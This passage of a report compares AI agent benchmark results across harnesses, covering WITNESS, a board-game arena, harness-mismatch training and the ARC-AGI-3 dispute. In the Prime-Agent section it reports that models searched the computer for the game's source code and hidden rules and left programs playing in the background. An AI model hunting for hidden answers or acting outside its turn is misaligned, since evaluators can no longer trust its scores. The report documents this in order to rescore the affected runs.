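Kimi K3 leads Opus 4.8 by 1.85 points with the text board (standard error 2.6) and trails it by 2.24 points with the raw grid (standard error 1.8). Neither difference is reliable. The gap shifts by 4.09 points between the two harnesses, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 11, so the text board may well help both models equally.

The contrast with Opus 5 is much stronger. Opus 5 lost only 0.29 points without the text board, while Opus 4.8 lost 11.82 and Kimi K3 lost 15.91. Opus 4.8's loss was 11.5 points larger than Opus 5's (interval about 4 to 19), and Kimi K3's was 15.6 points larger (about 8 to 23). These intervals cover chance variation between runs on these 17 games, and other games could give different results. Qwen3.8-27B's loss of 5.39 points is harder to compare because it isn't clearly larger than Opus 5's in points, but it was 84% of Qwen's score.

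Opus 5 still depends heavily on other parts of the harness. Its score drops by about 19 points from the second row to the third, which keeps the raw grid but removes the memory and the other support. It seems to read the raw grid about as well as the text board, but it benefits from a record of what it has tried and learned.

### Five levels or twenty

The ranking of models also depends on how many levels the score covers. The results below are for the four models that scored highest over five levels in the WITNESS harness. Each model played the 17 games five times, for 85 runs per model.

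| Model | Score over 5 levels | Score over 20 levels | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.4 ± 3.7 | 8.3 ± 2.7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 ± 2.0 | 9.4 ± 2.2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 ± 2.0 | 12.8 ± 1.1 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 ± 0.9 | 11.3 ± 0.9 | 10 |

Fable 5 leads Astra Pro by 6.6 points over five levels and trails it by 4.5 over twenty. Both gaps are about 3.5 standard errors, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the reversal. The early levels introduce the rules on small grids, while the later ones require longer paths on larger grids. Fable 5 may be better at discovering rules and Astra Pro better at applying them.

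Astra Pro's lead over twenty levels comes from a small part of the test. The two models solved nearly the same number of levels, 414 for Fable 5 and 399 for Astra Pro, and half of Astra Pro's levels came from the ten runs it completed. Astra Pro could lose its lead on a different set of 17 games with fewer that suit it.

Opus 5 could use 16,000 tokens for reasoning and 32,000 for its whole reply, while the other three models ran at maximum effort with a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply. The shared harness gave all four the same games and prompts, but these different settings could have lowered Opus 5's score.

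### Telling the model the rules

A model can fail at WITNESS because it doesn't discover the rules or because it can't use them. Ning and colleagues separated these causes by adding a rule card to the prompt that states how the game works and how to win. As a control, they wrote a prompt of the same length with general advice on observing and testing ideas. Both texts explained what each button does, so the difference in scores between them comes mainly from the rules.

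The experiments used eight public games, five seeds and the first five levels, with separate reasoning switched off and replies limited to 8,192 tokens. The scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables because the games and settings differ.

| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 ± 11.4 | 63.6 ± 3.7 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 ± 2.4 | 68.8 ± 3.0 | 98.6 ± 0.0 |
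| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 ± 5.0 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 10.1 ± 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on other WITNESS games | 15.9 ± 3.4 | 20.2 ± 4.8 | 47.7 ± 5.0 |

Compared with general advice, the rule card raised Opus 5's score by 34.2 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 1.0. Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs with the card, so its main difficulty on these levels was discovering the rules. The original Qwen model must have had another problem, because knowing the rules barely helped it.

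The bottom row shows that training can remove much of that problem. After ten rounds of reinforcement learning on 22 other games, the same Qwen model gained 27.5 points from the card. It solved all five levels in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 6 before training. The output limit probably lowered its score. With the card, 57% of its replies contained no plan, usually because the model ran out of tokens first, and the harness then played a random move.

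### Levels that code solved

Prime-Agent raised all four models' scores by at least 20 points, but these scores don't measure the same thing as scores without it, because the model can write programs that read the screen, search for paths and submit them. In some runs, a program went on to solve the next level before the model had seen it. The models also searched the computer for the game's source code and hidden rules but didn't find them.

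Ning and colleagues rescored these runs in two ways. The first excludes a level if a program solved it without a new call to the model, submitted at least three wrong paths in one go, or kept playing in the background. The second also excludes a level if code worked out the winning moves. In both, an excluded level and all later levels in that run score zero.

| Scoring | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
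|---|---|---|---|---|
| As played | 68.11 | 59.88 | 47.99 | 26.60 |
| Model took part in every credited level | 55.29 | 37.24 | 42.22 | 23.53 |
| Model chose the winning moves without code | 4.37 | 0.14 | 9.20 | 5.86 |

The bottom row largely reflects how early each model turned to code, because in Prime-Agent a model that used a solver on the first level lost credit for the whole run. Both Claude models rank behind Qwen3.8-27B in that row, but this isn't evidence that they are worse at the game without code. Opus 5 scored about 30 in the WITNESS harness, where it couldn't run any. The researchers also warn against reading these figures as scores without code, which would require runs where the models can't use it.

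### A reversal that needs more matches

While *WITNESS* tests one kind of puzzle, *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents compete in ten strategy board games, including Splendor, Azul and 7 Wonders. An agent's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of. In the main study, 12 complete agents played 480 three-player matches. GPT-5.6 Sol took the top two places, scoring 75.6% in the OpenCode harness and 75.4% in Codex, so switching between these harnesses made no clear difference to its average.

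Agents in the main study faced different opponents, so separate tests of the harness kept the starting position, seat and opponents the same. Two models played Splendor and 7 Wonders in both OpenCode and Qwen Code, and each of the four percentages below comes from 18 matches.

| Model | OpenCode | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.3 | 63.9 |

DeepSeek leads the Qwen model by 25 points in OpenCode but trails it by 5.6 in Qwen Code. The Qwen model therefore gained 30.6 points more than DeepSeek from the switch to Qwen Code. With eighteen matches for each combination of model and harness, the 95% interval runs from −5.6 to 69.4, so Qwen Code may suit Qwen models especially well, or the two models may benefit equally.

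In another test, Qwen3.8-Max's score in Splendor rose from 33.3% to 91.7% when the harness was changed from OpenCode to Qwen Code. The model did better with Qwen Code in all six matched pairs, but the difference is not significant after correction for the study's four comparisons ($p\approx 0.03$ before correction, 0.125 after).

With only six pairs, though, this test could not have given a significant result after correction, even with all six in the same direction. Eight pairs, all in the same direction, would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment.

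The benefit also varied by game. In the main study, Qwen3.8-Max averaged 29.7 points more with Qwen Code than with OpenCode across four games about arranging pieces in space. Across the other six games, the two harnesses averaged the same, because Qwen Code's gains in some cancelled its large loss in Ark Nova. The researchers grouped the games this way after seeing the scores, so the pattern needs to be tested on new games.

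### Models trained in one harness

A harness can suit a model because developers trained the model in that harness. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B to complete simple web tasks. Each observation listed the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions under separate headings. When they reversed the order of these parts and left everything else the same, the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

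A person could complete the tasks equally well with either order. Reassigning the action codes also hurt performance, with success rates of 57% to 68%, but showing the actions as a list made almost no difference.

To explain such losses, the researchers split the return $J$, the reward that an agent earns in a harness, into two parts:

$$J=C-M.$$

The return is $C - M$, where the ceiling $C$ is the best return any model could achieve in that harness and the mismatch $M$ is how much this model loses through its own choices. The return includes a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, so it isn't a success rate. It was $0.438-0.015=0.423$ with the original order and $0.438-0.484=-0.046$ with the reversed order. The ceiling stayed the same, so the entire drop came from mismatch.

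The formula also explains why the better of two harnesses can score lower in a test. One new harness let the agent make two clicks in a single decision. This raised the ceiling slightly but raised the trained model's mismatch about ten times as much, so the model did worse. After more training in the new harness, the model did better than it had originally, and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old harness.

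Mu and colleagues examined nine harness changes that had lowered the return of a model with fixed weights. Seven of the new harnesses had a higher ceiling, and with each of them the model beat its original result after further training. The other two had a lower ceiling and produced no gain.

If a company can't retrain the model, the harness that scores higher on the first test is the right choice. But a developer who plans to train the model further could rely on that test and discard the harness that would eventually work best.

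These experiments used a very small model trained on three families of web tasks in one fixed format. Large models are trained on many formats and are probably less fragile, and Opus 5's score barely changed when the WITNESS text board was removed. The tasks were also simple enough for the researchers to calculate the ceiling exactly, which isn't possible in most games.

Getting used to the harness may also explain part of the improvement from training in *WITNESS*. Training raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the private games from 2.1 to 5.4, with separate reasoning switched off. These games had new rules but used the same harness as the training games, including the board and the reply format. The model also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four outside tests of reasoning, such as breaking ciphers, which familiarity with the harness can't easily explain.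 A direct test would compare the original and trained models on the private games in a different harness.

### The argument over ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed about which harness gives a fair score on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize wanted to know whether a model can handle a problem that nobody prepared it for. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a custom harness can make this hard to tell, because people can build their own solutions into it. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A harness can also include general strategies for this type of game, in which case the score partly measures the skill of the people who built the harness.

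Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

The harness carried over almost perfectly to one of these two games and not at all to the other, so success on a few games is a poor guide to how a custom harness will do on the rest. The paper concludes that performance on games the builders had seen doesn't carry over to games they hadn't. These results don't quite show that, because neither game was among the three the builders had used. They do show that Opus 4.6 could read the TR87 screen well enough to play, so its earlier zero didn't come from an unreadable display.

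OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded private reasoning and so tested its models in conditions that few users of ChatGPT or Codex would encounter. It recommends comparing models with the settings its products use. It also mentions an earlier case in which a low score on a public benchmark turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

The worry about custom harnesses doesn't apply well to these settings, because keeping earlier reasoning and summarising old turns adds no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3, and the same settings are used for ordinary work. ARC Prize's rules also allowed models to use any tools their providers ran behind the interface. ARC Prize predicted in its launch paper that the best general ideas from harnesses would move into the providers' systems, as step-by-step reasoning had. The boundary between model and harness therefore depends partly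 on which company runs the software.

OpenAI's proposal makes it harder to compare models from different companies. If each model runs with its own provider's features, models from different companies never share a harness, so the formula from *MedicalHarness* can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. The scores still compare complete agents, which is the comparison a customer choosing between them needs.

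Using the same harness for every model avoids this problem but may still favour some models. Mu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can do badly in an unfamiliar harness even when it has the skills for the task. ARC Prize would probably answer that coping with unfamiliar conditions is part of general intelligence, and it does say that a future general AI should succeed in the minimal harness. Success in that harness is a reasonable standard for such an AI, but a poor predictor of how well today's agents will work in their usual software.

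Zhu and colleagues recommend ranking models and complete agents separately, and ARC Prize comes close to this by publishing both results. The researchers also advise benchmark designers who change a harness to run some of the same models in the old and new versions, as ARC Prize did with Astra.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, partly because the people it tested had no code interpreter or notepad.

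### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret a comparison of agents if the report states:

- **What it compares:** models, harnesses or complete agents. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores answer different questions.
- **The model's settings:** including reasoning effort and output limits, which differed between Opus 5 and its closest rivals in *WITNESS*.
- **What the harness shows and remembers:** Opus 4.8 lost half its score without the text board, while Opus 5 lost almost nothing.
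- **Whether the agent could run code:** and, if so, how much of the play the code did. Most of the levels that models solved in Prime-Agent depended on it.
- **Which tasks and levels count:** Fable 5 leads Astra Pro over five levels and trails it over twenty.
- **What the developers had seen or trained on:** the Duke harness worked on one new game and failed on another, and a small web agent failed when its familiar observations changed order.
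- **How many episodes ended without an answer:** these explained many of the differences between harnesses in *MedicalHarness*.
- **The uncertainty of the difference itself:** the board-game study found an apparent reversal of 30.6 points, but its interval included zero.
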